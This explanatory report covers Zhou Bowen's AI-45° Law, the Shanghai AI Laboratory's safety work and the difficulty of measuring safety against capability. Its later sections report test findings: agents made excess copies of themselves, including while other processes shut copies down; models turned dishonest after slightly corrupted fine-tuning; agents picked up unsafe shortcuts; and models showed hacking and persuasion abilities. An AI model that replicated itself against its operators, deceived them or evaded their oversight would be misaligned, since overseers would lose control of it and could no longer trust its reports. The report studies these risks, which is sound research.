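# Zhou Bowen and the AI-45° Law: advancing AI safety in step with capability

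## Who is Zhou Bowen, and what problem did he describe in 2024?

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds large AI models and tests them for safety. In July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he introduced the AI-45° Law, the principle that over the long run the safety of AI systems should improve at the same pace as their abilities, so that a graph of safety against ability rises at 45 degrees. He proposed it as a remedy because he thought the whole field had put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe.

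### From IBM to the Shanghai laboratory

Zhou spent most of his career in corporate research. According to *Bowen Zhou*, his faculty page at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he worked at IBM from March 2003 to September 2017, first as a research scientist and later as a director in IBM Research and chief scientist of the Watson Group. He then moved to JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, where he ran the cloud and AI business until November 2021 and was founding dean of its AI research institute. That December, he founded Frontis.ai. Xu (2022) reported in *Former Head of JD.Com's AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* that Tsinghua gave him a tenured professorship in electronic engineering in May 2022.

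His own research was on getting machines to process language. His group's page, TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, most prominently features a 2017 paper on "self-attention", a way for a model to learn how much weight to give each word when it turns a sentence into numbers. The group says the paper anticipated some ideas behind the Transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. He also worked on summarizing documents automatically.

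Zhou's published work dealt with safety before 2024. He and seven co-authors wrote "Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices", published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Tsinghua University lists its subjects as fairness, robustness (whether a system holds up when its inputs change or someone tampers with them), explainability and privacy. These are concerns for companies that use machine learning on their customers, and they differ from concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Zhou has said that he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but the Logogram blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* dates his public engagement with AI safety to more recent years.

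Sources disagree about when he took over the laboratory. The Tsinghua page gives 1 April 2024. *Profile*, published by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, gives July and treats his WAIC talk as his inaugural speech. The Tsinghua date is better because it is exact and comes from his own employer. July probably reflects his first big public appearance in the job. Either way, he was new to the post when he gave the speech.

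### What kind of body the laboratory is

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory at the 2020 WAIC (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute" in a recruiting notice, China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*. According to MERICS, China's "New R&D Institutes" are state-backed laboratories that work at the front of AI development, a role that large technology companies fill in the United States. In 2025 Shanghai's science and technology commission and the laboratory jointly issued a grant programme on large models for AGI, with 500,000 yuan for each project in basic theory (NYU Shanghai, *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*).

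The laboratory also develops its own models. In January 2024 it released the language model InternLM2 with the AI company SenseTime and two universities, as Liu (2024) reported in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*. On 4 February 2026 it published Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the model has 512 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses eight of them for any given problem, so only about 22 billion parameters are active at once.

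The laboratory also tests models, both its own and other people's. Its platform OpenCompass runs standard examinations on language models, and its benchmark SALAD-Bench checks, among other things, whether a model will help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Both examples come from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American government institutes for AI safety. The institute's researchers picked the laboratory as one of the most promising, but noted that its main purposes are to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs, and that safety is not its stated focus. Zhou therefore runs an organisation that works on both capability and safety, the two halves of his graph, and his complaint that safety trails behind is about a field in which his own staff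 work.

### Capability, safety and alignment

Capability is what an AI system can do, such as write a working program, plan an experiment or pass a medical examination. Safety is how reliably the system avoids harmful behaviour while doing it. Alignment is narrower, and means making the system's behaviour match what people intend and value. It is one way to improve safety. Another is to filter out a badly aligned model's worst answers, which makes the system safer without changing the model itself.

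In the usual way of building a language model, safety comes late. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, with the task of predicting what comes next, and much of its capability comes from this stage. It will at that point continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. Developers then fine-tune it, which means further training on a much smaller set of example answers that people have written or approved. After that they often use human feedback: people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. (Both steps also make a model more useful, so they are not purely safety measures.)

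The next step is red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find out where it fails. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes how students at the Shanghai laboratory use algorithms to generate and rewrite trick questions. One question is about the geography of a nonexistent place, the Azkaban Desert in central Africa. Another is whether a woman three months pregnant can take a particular allergy drug. The models tested failed to spot the false information and the risks in such questions. Finally, developers add guardrails that filter what goes into and comes out of the finished product, and sometimes watermarks that identify a text or picture as machine-made.

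By the time most of this starts, the capability already exists. Zhou's complaint in 2024 was in large part about that order of events.

### The speech of July 2024

Zhou spoke at the conference's plenary session on 4 July. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported the talk at length in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (roughly, "Making AI both clever and trustworthy"), published that day in the Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai paper. Zhou began by listing risks in the order in which he thought they worried the public: data leaks, misuse of data, privacy and copyright; malicious use, including forgery and disinformation; bias and discrimination; disruption to the structure of employment; and the loss of human control, which he mentioned as something that happens in science fiction films. He said these dangers had begun to show, but most were still potential. He also reminded the audience of the open letter of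 May 2023 in which hundreds of scientists and public figures asked the world to treat the risks of AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Zhou's placing of loss of control in the plenary talk is curious, because he was less guarded the next day. In closing remarks at a smaller forum on frontier AI safety, he named it, along with malicious use and systemic risks to society, as a danger that grows as the technology approaches "SuperAI", according to the host, Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites those remarks as evidence that he is a prominent Chinese voice on severe risks. The plenary setting didn't rule the subject out, since the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (姚期智), on a panel at the same session, listed a threat to human survival among three kinds of AI risk and said it was one of the two that concern scientists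 more. Zhou may have focused on the public's worries in the plenary talk and saved his own for the specialists.

Zhou told the plenary that all these worries stem from AI's unbalanced development. He showed a graph with capability growing exponentially along the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where he placed red teaming, safety labels, guardrails and evaluations. He described these familiar techniques as scattered, fragmented and after the fact. Progress in safety, he said, lags far behind progress in performance, which leaves AI development 跛脚 ("lame" or "crippled").

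He attributed the imbalance to a huge difference in what people put into AI safety and capability. He compared the two on how systematic the research is, how concentrated the talent is, how strong the commercial drive is, and how much computing power each gets. Gao and colleagues do not record his reasoning on each point. The commercial reasoning is easy to infer, since a company can charge more for a more capable model but can't bill anyone for a disaster that didn't happen.

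Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes Zhou as saying that "only 1 percent of investment" goes to AI security or to work that puts safety first. In the quotation, Zhou gives no source for the figure and doesn't specify whose investment he means (the world's, China's, or that of the leading developers). The longer account in the Xinmin Evening News does not include the figure, which is best read as an order of magnitude. For comparison, two other speakers at the forum on 5 July wanted larger shares for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third.

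Even an exact figure for the gap in spending would not quite prove Zhou's claim that safety has fallen behind. Money, talent and computing power are inputs, and a field can progress with little if its problems are easy, or make no progress despite having a lot. A spending gap therefore shows neglect more directly than it shows a lag in safety itself. Researchers at the same forum gave better support for the claim about safety. In one panel, Dawn Song of Berkeley, two Chinese professors and Shao Jing, who led the Shanghai laboratory's team on large-model safety, agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models are safe. A panel on testing agreed that current safety evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but much of it came from outside Zhou's laboratory, and it concerns what the techniques can do rather than what is spent on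 them.

### "Crippled AI"

The lame-leg metaphor appeared in English five months later, when *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used the term "crippled AI" for AI whose capability has outpaced its safety. The position paper, dated 3 December 2024, argues for a view and reports no experiments. It has four authors, all from the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, with Zhou listed last. Its arguments belong to all four, whereas the speech was Zhou's own.

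The paper criticizes existing safety work as reactive and fragmented. Reactive work fixes failures after they happen. Testers find a phrasing that gets a model to explain something dangerous, developers train the model not to answer it, and a later model with new abilities fails in new ways that nobody has looked for yet. If capabilities grow quickly, developers who wait for each failure will always be fixing the previous model's problems.

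Fragmentation is a separate problem that more testing would not fix. Yang and colleagues discuss the limits of red teaming, watermarks and guardrails. Red teaming covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. A watermark may show that a machine wrote a page, but it does not make the page any safer. A guardrail stops the outputs its designers foresaw but leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. Each tool does its job, but together they do not form a system, and nobody can combine their results to say how safe the whole is.

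In the AI-45° Law paper, "trustworthiness" generally means safety in a broad sense, covering ordinary unreliability as well as catastrophe. Zhou's list at WAIC was similarly broad, and included both copyright and runaway machines. This breadth makes the claim that "safety lags behind" harder to define precisely, since a model can become much better at protecting privacy while remaining just as willing to help build a weapon.

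### The speech and the official formula

Chinese policy already had a phrase for balancing the two sides, which a Fudan University report gives as 发展与安全统筹并举, "coordinating development and security and pursuing both together". The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which is why English versions of Zhou's remarks sometimes say "AI security". His speech was consistent with this policy. Xinhua Silk Road reported that Premier Li Qiang, at the opening ceremony the same day, also spoke of the challenges AI raises in law, security, employment and ethics. Wenhui Daily (2024), another Shanghai paper, observed that the six earlier conferences had centred on development and that this was the first to openly emphasise governance.

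Within two weeks, the Communist Party's leadership took a similar position. Its Third Plenum, a meeting on 15–18 July that sets the country's domestic goals, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and a party study guide added that development must not sacrifice safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

Zhou seems to have done more than repeat the party line. According to Logogram, Chinese experts seldom contradict the party in public, but they have a good deal of room where the leadership has not settled on a view, so what they choose to stress is some evidence of what they think. The official formula calls for both development and safety without specifying a proportion between them. Zhou called for equal rates of progress and said that safety was behind. Logogram also argues that such statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of them come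 from Chinese-language events with Chinese audiences. That argument is weaker for this speech, which Zhou gave at an international conference with foreign guests in the hall.

Xi Jinping's first known public reference to loss of control in AI specifically came at WAIC in July 2026, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in DigiChina's *Forum*. Zhou had raised the risk with specialists in Shanghai two years earlier. Even after Xi's remark, Arcesati doubted that China's leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as alignment researchers do.

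## What does the AI-45° Law require, and can it be measured?

Under the AI-45° Law, safety should keep pace with capability over the long run. Yang and colleagues present it as a guiding principle for reaching trustworthy AGI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on the risks of 18 leading models, states more briefly that safety and capability "should ideally be synchronized". Most of the difficulties with the law arise because the 2024 paper gives no units for capability or safety, the two axes of the graph.

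Zhou's wording in his July 2024 speech is looser in allowing short-term swings and stricter in setting an upper limit. As Gao and colleagues reported it, safety and performance should develop "broadly" along 45° in the long term, and development must not stay below 45° for long. It must not stay above 45° for long either, because that would hold back progress and industrial use. The 2024 paper has no upper limit, but Xinhua Silk Road repeated Zhou's a year later, so it was probably deliberate.

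In the same speech, Zhou asked for a technical system that puts safety first while still letting performance grow. Putting safety first means giving up capability whenever the two conflict, which does not fit easily with balancing them, since a balance sometimes requires giving up safety. He may only have meant that developers should think about safety earlier.

The word "law" can also mislead. Moore's law describes a trend that held for decades, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, whereas Zhou's law is a norm for how AI should develop. He proposed it because he thought safety wasn't keeping pace with capability, and his laboratory has since reported more evidence that it isn't. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained for safety, says recent gains in reasoning have often moved AI further from the law. The risk report found that safety scores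 gradually declined in newer models for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion (AI agents secretly working together). Findings like these would refute a claim that safety does keep pace with capability, but they don't refute Zhou's claim that it should.

### Red lines and yellow lines

Yang and colleagues add two kinds of limit to the graph. A red line is a boundary beyond which a system could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. A yellow line, set before the red one, is a warning that triggers stricter testing and safeguards.

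They took their red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, lists five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
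- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
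- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

The other four lines depend on the one against deception, because tests for them are worth little if a system can fool the testers. The signatories also make developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

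For the yellow line, the paper cites the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024. Under the statement, developers would make their case to their own country's authorities.

On Zhou's graph the dangerous region is the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. A developer whose path falls below the diagonal would reach the yellow line first and then the red line. Not all five red lines fit this pattern, however. The one on power seeking does, because it prohibits behaviour that better safety could prevent at any level of capability. But the one on cyberattacks prohibits an ability, so taken literally, a system skilled enough at hacking would cross it however well it behaves. A system could therefore be exactly on the diagonal and still cross a red line, so developers would have to check both.

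### The comparison with company thresholds

Yang and colleagues relate the yellow line to the Responsible Scaling Policy of the American developer Anthropic. Under such a policy, a company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to particular protections once a model has them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, and these usually include risk assessment, capability and risk thresholds, mitigations, governance arrangements and commitments to pause.

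The yellow line works in much the same way, but the 45° line applies all the time. A threshold policy requires nothing extra until a model reaches the threshold, and then it requires something specific, such as better protection against theft of the model. Nobody has to decide how much "safety" that protection adds up to. The 45° line also covers the long stretches between thresholds, when a company might otherwise neglect research that takes years to produce results. Using it as a test, however, requires putting all of safety on one axis and all of capability on the other, in units that make a step along one comparable to a step along the other.

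### What "the same rate" could mean

The angle depends on the units used to measure safety and capability. Suppose capability rises from 40 to 80 on some scale while safety rises from 20 to 40. Both have doubled, so they have grown at the same rate in percentage terms, but safety gained 20 points while capability gained 40, which is a slope of 0.5, or an angle of about 27°. If someone then rescales the safety test so that every old point counts as two, safety rises from 40 to 80, the slope becomes 1, and the angle becomes 45°, even though the system hasn't changed.

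In the second case, the units are settled. Capability stands at 60 and safety at 30, and each gains 10 points a year. The path runs at exactly 45°, but 30 points below the diagonal. After four years, capability is at 100 and safety at 70, so the gap is still 30. That should not satisfy anyone who thinks, as Zhou does, that safety has already fallen behind.

| Meaning of "the same rate" | Capability 40 to 80, safety 20 to 40 | Capability 60, safety 30, each gaining 10 a year |
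|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage growth | Yes | No, safety grows faster |
| Equal points gained (a 45° slope) | No, the slope is 27° | Yes |
| Equal level (a place on the diagonal) | No | No |

Zhou's phrase "below 45°" could refer to the slope or the position, and the two readings conflict when safety has to catch up. To reach the diagonal in three years in the second case, safety would have to gain 20 points a year, a slope of about 63°. Zhou rules out a long stay above 45°, so a rule about slope would forbid this catch-up, while a rule about position would call for it. The position reading makes better sense of his complaint that safety lags far behind, but the slope reading is closer to how people usually state the principle.

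### Can safety go on one scale?

Published criticism of the 45° line is hard to find. Logogram says Chinese scientists' views on AI risk are sometimes fuzzy in the details, but its specific objections to the 2024 paper concern the Causal Ladder, the paper's classification of safety techniques. The objections below are this report's own unless they name a source.

Zhou and his co-authors use the word "safety" broadly, and there is no objective way to decide how many points of privacy protection make up for a point of refusing to help with a weapon. The measurement also depends on the type of scale. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, then 1%, then 0.1%, its safety score goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9. Each step cuts harmful answers tenfold, but the first adds nine points and the second adds only 0.9. A percentage also stops at 100, so if capability has no ceiling, the path must eventually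 fall below 45° however good the safety work is.

In the laboratory's own results, the angle depends on which tests are counted. *SafeWork-R1* plots a model's safety and capability at successive stages of training, and describes the joint improvement as achieving the law. The model started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Training raised its average score from 63.4 to 89.2 on four safety tests and from 61.2 to 68.9 on five tests of general reasoning. Gains of 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in reasoning give an angle of about 73°. Replacing the safety tests with the report's tests of moral values gives about 63°. Keeping the original safety tests but adding a test of following instructions to the general average gives about 80°, because the model's score on that test fell from 86.3 to 74.9.

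The original Qwen model scored 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, so it was already slightly above the diagonal. Three of the four other models in the comparison were also above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 49.3 for capability and 68.7 for safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was below it by less than three points. The sensible conclusion is that a point on one set of tests is not equivalent to a point on the other, because otherwise these scores would mean that the field had no safety lag in 2025, the opposite of what the laboratory believes. The report does show that both scores rose, but without a common scale they don't establish an angle.

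It is also unclear what the line should track. Zhou spoke about AI development as a whole over the long term, but a graph of one model at several stages of training covers much less. Many models could each become safer during training while the field as a whole became less safe.

The best reply is that economists face a similar problem with price indexes. A price index combines bread, rent and bus fares using weights that somebody chose, and it is useful because everyone uses the same basket. Safety researchers could likewise agree on a basket of tests, set both axes to 100 in some starting year, and measure growth from there, which would give the angle a definite meaning. However, safety and capability would then count as balanced in the starting year by definition. If that year were 2024, the graph would not show the lag that led Zhou to propose the law.

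The laboratory has not built such an index. Its 2025 risk report gives each model a capability score, but the score is relative to the other models tested. On each test, the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. This is a reasonable way to compare models in a given month, but it can't show growth over time because the strongest model on each test will always score 1.

### Are safety and capability separate things?

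Plotting safety against capability is informative only if the two can move separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. It combined a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, and checked how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) followed that score. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with the capability score, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. More capable models also tended to be more sycophantic (repeating the user's opinion back) and to have more knowledge useful for making weapons.

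"Safetywashing" is named for the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Whoever picks the benchmarks therefore largely determines the angle of the line on Zhou's graph. When a company trains a bigger model, the line rises automatically if the benchmarks track capability, but falls if they test for dangerous knowledge.

The second case has already come up at the laboratory. For one part of the 2025 risk report, its researchers gave models forty hacking challenges and defined the safety score as 1 minus the share solved. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b solved none and scored 1, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the most capable models tested, solved a quarter and scored 0.75. Much of the trade-off between capability and safety that the report calls inherent comes from this definition, which counts hacking skill as a lack of safety. To raise safety on this scale along with capability,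 as the 45° line requires, a developer would have to make its model worse at hacking, a skill that is also useful for defence.

Later results give more support to the idea of two axes, as long as the tests measure what a model does and not just what it could do. In another experiment in the same report, AI agents looking after an overloaded computer service could make copies of themselves to keep it running. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b made more copies than it needed in every trial, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which is at least as capable, did the job without ever making too many. In an update of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that extra training could make models much harder to manipulate, cutting the shift in their opinions by up to 62%, without reducing their general capabilities. Safety can therefore change independently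 of capability. Zhou's graph needs a vertical axis made from tests of this sort, and Ren and colleagues' advice that every safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability would help in choosing them.

### Is an equal rate enough?

Even if safety and capability could be measured perfectly, equal progress in both might be too little, because a more capable system can do more damage when it fails. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million, an expected loss of $1 million a year. Its successor is twice as safe, with a 0.5% chance of an accident, but it runs more important things, so an accident would cost $1 billion. The expected loss rises to $5 million a year even though safety has doubled. Whether safety has kept pace with capability depends on how much capability the successor gained, and damage need not grow in proportion to capability.

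Zhou's defenders have two decent answers. One is the red lines, which limit the worst outcomes regardless of the slope. The other is to build the stakes into the safety scale, so that a system that can do ten times the damage needs a tenfold lower chance of failure to keep the same score. Equal progress in safety and capability would then reduce risk. But scoring a system this way would consist almost entirely of estimating how likely and how harmful accidents that have never happened would be, and the 45° line adds little to that estimate.

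Zhou's law also bars staying above the line, where safety is ahead of capability. There is some reason for this limit. A model that refused every request would be very safe but useless, and developers do make models too cautious. *SafeWork-R1* includes a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Delay can also harm patients if a hospital waits an extra five years for a good diagnostic tool. But these problems come from particular ways of making AI safer. If a developer makes a model safer with no loss of usefulness, speed or money, the model moves above the line, yet it is hard to see what anyone has lost. And if safety work does make a model less useful, that should already show up on the capability axis. The limit makes more sense as a rule about budgets, because a dollar spent on safety can't also be spent on capability. At present the limit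 has little practical effect on Zhou's own account, since he thinks the field is well below the line.

### What should a developer do when safety lags?

In the second invented case, with capability at 60 and safety at 30, there are two ways to reach the diagonal in three years. Safety can gain 20 points a year while capability continues to gain 10, or safety can continue to gain 10 while capability stops. The law does not distinguish between them, but a company would regard them as very different instructions, and only the second is available if nobody knows how to speed up safety progress.

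Zhou's statements lean towards speeding up safety. In 2024 he complained about how little money, talent and computing power it gets. In June 2026, Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported on an article in the magazine of China's internet regulator in which he argued that the country must stop treating safety as an afterthought and criticised companies for building models first and adding guardrails later. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been more explicit about preferring this to slowing capability. Logogram reports his view that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields, although he had also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

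The instruction to stop comes from the red lines in the risk framework that the laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going on, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The laboratory's risk report describes the second step as suspending "development and/or deployment" until the risks are adequately mitigated. Because of the "or", a company could keep training a model that it is not allowed to release.

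A developer that is far below the diagonal but has crossed no red line therefore has no clear duty to slow down. It must only avoid staying there for long, and Zhou gives no number for "long". Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, if a developer took two years to return to the diagonal, its agents would by then handle tasks about eleven times as long.

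## How does the laboratory try to put the law into practice?

The AI-45° Law is a rule about rates of progress and doesn't specify what engineers should build. The laboratory has tried to put it into practice with a classification of safety techniques, a method of training models to be safe, and a programme of tests for dangerous abilities.

### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues presented the classification in the same 2024 paper as the law and called it the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. They based its structure on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who ranked questions about cause and effect on three rungs. The lowest rung is association, which covers questions such as whether patients who take a certain drug recover more often. The second is intervention, such as what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether a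 patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

The bottom layer of the laboratory's ladder, approximate alignment, corresponds to association. Its main technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns a pattern from good answers. The middle layer, intervenable, covers techniques that let people or other models step in and make changes. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers alter features or weights inside the network and observe how its behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues hope operators will eventually be able to follow a model's reasoning step by step and correct it midway. At the top layer, reflectable, a system reasons about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. One technique is the world model, a representation of the system's surroundings that lets it predict the effects of an action before acting.

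Yang and colleagues' diagram has hand-written safety specifications at the bottom, interactive ones in the middle and autonomous ones at the top. They describe reflection as a way for AI systems to determine which values are worth pursuing. This gives the top layer its own danger, because a system that started with bad values could reflect on them at length and become more attached to them. Reflection therefore depends on developers having got the values roughly right with the cruder techniques in the lower layers.

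Alongside the layers, Yang and colleagues define five levels of trustworthiness. At the first, perception, a system takes in information accurately. At the second, reasoning, people can follow and check its steps. The third, decision-making, mainly concerns systems that act in the physical world, whose actions should fit human values and allow people to intervene. At the fourth, autonomy, a system keeps itself within ethical limits while working alone, and at the fifth, collaboration, it works reliably with people and other AI systems. Higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer, which perception doesn't need at all. In 2024 Yang and colleagues put GPT-4 at the perception level and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at the reasoning level, because o1-preview did some checking of policy and safety as it reasoned. Zhou again used levels at WAIC in July 2025, where he presented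 a scale of AGI from L1 to L5.

Logogram questions how the ladder sorts techniques. Unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data such as private records, is on the bottom layer, while learning from human feedback is on the middle one. Yet developers often do unlearning by fine-tuning a model away from unwanted behaviour, which is similar to training it on feedback. Logogram also objects that some entries are research goals more than methods anyone can apply. For instance, the ladder lists scalable oversight as a technique, but it is the problem of how people can supervise systems that outperform them.

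The comparison with Pearl is also loose. Pearl's rungs are separated by a limit on what can be inferred, since data about what has happened can't in general settle what an intervention would do. No such limit separates the laboratory's layers. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights just as training on feedback does, so both are interventions in the ordinary sense. The ladder works well enough as a reading list, ordered roughly from established techniques to speculative ones, but a developer can't use it to work out how much safer a given technique will make a model.

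In the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing models lacked genuine self-reflection and self-correction. This was fair for chatbots that answered at once, but it is now out of date. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, routinely go back over their steps and change course.

The laboratory's tests suggest that reasoning has mixed effects on safety. In the 2025 risk report, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the hacking challenges with reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on. But when Liu and colleagues had the same model keep a computer service running while another process shut down copies of the model, it ran too many copies of itself in 70% of trials without reasoning and 40% with it.

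### "Make Safe AI" and SafeWork-R1

Zhou's slogan for building safety in from the start is "Make Safe AI", as opposed to "Make AI Safe". Shanghai AI Lab uses both phrases on the page of its AI45 research group, whose stated mission is to develop safety and capability together. *R²AI* (2025), a paper that takes up the 45° law, explains "Make Safe AI" as designing systems to be safe by construction. It also argues that safety can't be a one-time guarantee and must keep adapting as intelligence grows. These two ideas are in tension, because engineers who call something safe by construction usually mean that they can guarantee its safety.

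According to Logogram, Zhou regards the SafeWork projects as his main effort to act on the slogan. The central one is *SafeWork-R1*, the July 2025 report on a model of the same name. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles both text and images, and trained it further in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on worked examples so that it learned to reason at length.
2. They used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards answers that score well. The score combined safety, values, knowledge and general ability.
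3. They trained it to reason more briefly, on the view that overthinking harms safety as well as speed.
4. They taught it to search outside sources and to use its own knowledge to filter out unreliable results.

Other models, called verifiers, do much of the scoring. To train the safety verifier, the researchers assembled 45,000 examples that combine text and images and cover 400 subcategories of risk. They also added 20,000 harmless questions, because a verifier trained only on dangerous ones may learn to reward refusing everything. On the laboratory's own test set, the safety verifier judged 85.7% of answers correctly, compared with 77.9% for GPT-4.1. It was still wrong about one time in seven, which matters because a model trained by reinforcement learning tends to learn behavior that the verifier rewards by mistake.

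The finished model scored 92.0% on MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether pictures can lead a model to give harmful answers, 90.5% on SIUO, which pairs pictures and questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and 65.3% on Flames, a Chinese test of values. The researchers report that it beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 on these tests, and that it improved on the original Qwen by an average of 46.54% in safety and 13.45% in general ability. These improvements seem to be percentages of the starting score, since they are much larger than the gains in points given in the previous section. On Zhou's graph, the training moves the model up and, to a lesser extent, to the right.

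In one example from the report, a user asks for help with balance and control while snowboarding and attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city street. The model's response gives the advice, followed by a warning that urban snowboarding is risky and that the user should check that the place is safe and legal. The researchers call such cases safety "aha moments". They also measured how much information the model's internal state at each word carried about a reference answer. The measure jumped at certain words, usually safety-related ones such as "remember" and "avoid". This is some evidence that the model represents safety internally, though it doesn't establish that those representations cause the warnings.

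Logogram objects that the method does not obviously differ from how leading developers already train their models. Researchers working on safety by design usually look for new architectures that people can understand better, or for mathematical guarantees about behaviour, whereas SafeWork-R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning like many other reasoning models. The starting point strengthens the objection, because SafeWork-R1's developers used the "Instruct" version of Qwen, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They made a finished model safer, which Zhou tells developers not to do in his slogan.

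The researchers come closest to a reply when they contrast their method with learning from human feedback. They argue that feedback only teaches a model what people prefer, while their method teaches it to reason about safety. Since the same base model improved on tests of both safety and general ability, they can fairly claim that safety training need not reduce general ability much. They also repeated the method on three other models, including one with only 7 billion parameters. But "Make Safe AI" in the full sense would mean building safety into the first stage of training, and SafeWork-R1 doesn't test that.

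Another SafeWork project, on the formal verification of AI-written code, comes closer to safety by construction, because it aims to prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

### The risk framework and the 2026 results

The laboratory and Concordia AI developed the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets red and yellow lines for particular dangers. The laboratory then tested models against it, and Zhou co-wrote both the 2025 report and the February 2026 update. The update, by Liu and colleagues, covers five kinds of risk. It adds 13 models to the tests, all available by the end of January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though developers have since released stronger ones.

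In the cyber offence test, AI agents tried to break into 32 simulated environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a score of 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. No model completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one part of a network to reach the next. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but their table of scores shows that three models, including the top two, completed one of the three firewall tasks. The table is probably right, because the overall scores add up only if those successes are counted. The discrepancy matters because a model that can get past a working defence is much more dangerous than one that can only break into unprotected machines.

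The same skills can help defenders make software safer. Liu and colleagues had one agent repeatedly attack a piece of software and another repair it. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90% of the cases without once breaking the service. When the agents cooperated instead, the service broke in up to 60% of cases.

In a persuasion test, ten models each tried to change another AI model's opinion, and each succeeded more than 80% of the time. The extra training described in the previous section makes the listening model harder to persuade, but it doesn't protect a person who is talking to a persuasive model.

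Liu and colleagues found that deception is easy to cause by accident. When as little as 1–5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, models became dishonest about unrelated subjects, and cleaning the data helped only partly. Agents that could save memories and build their own tools often picked up unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

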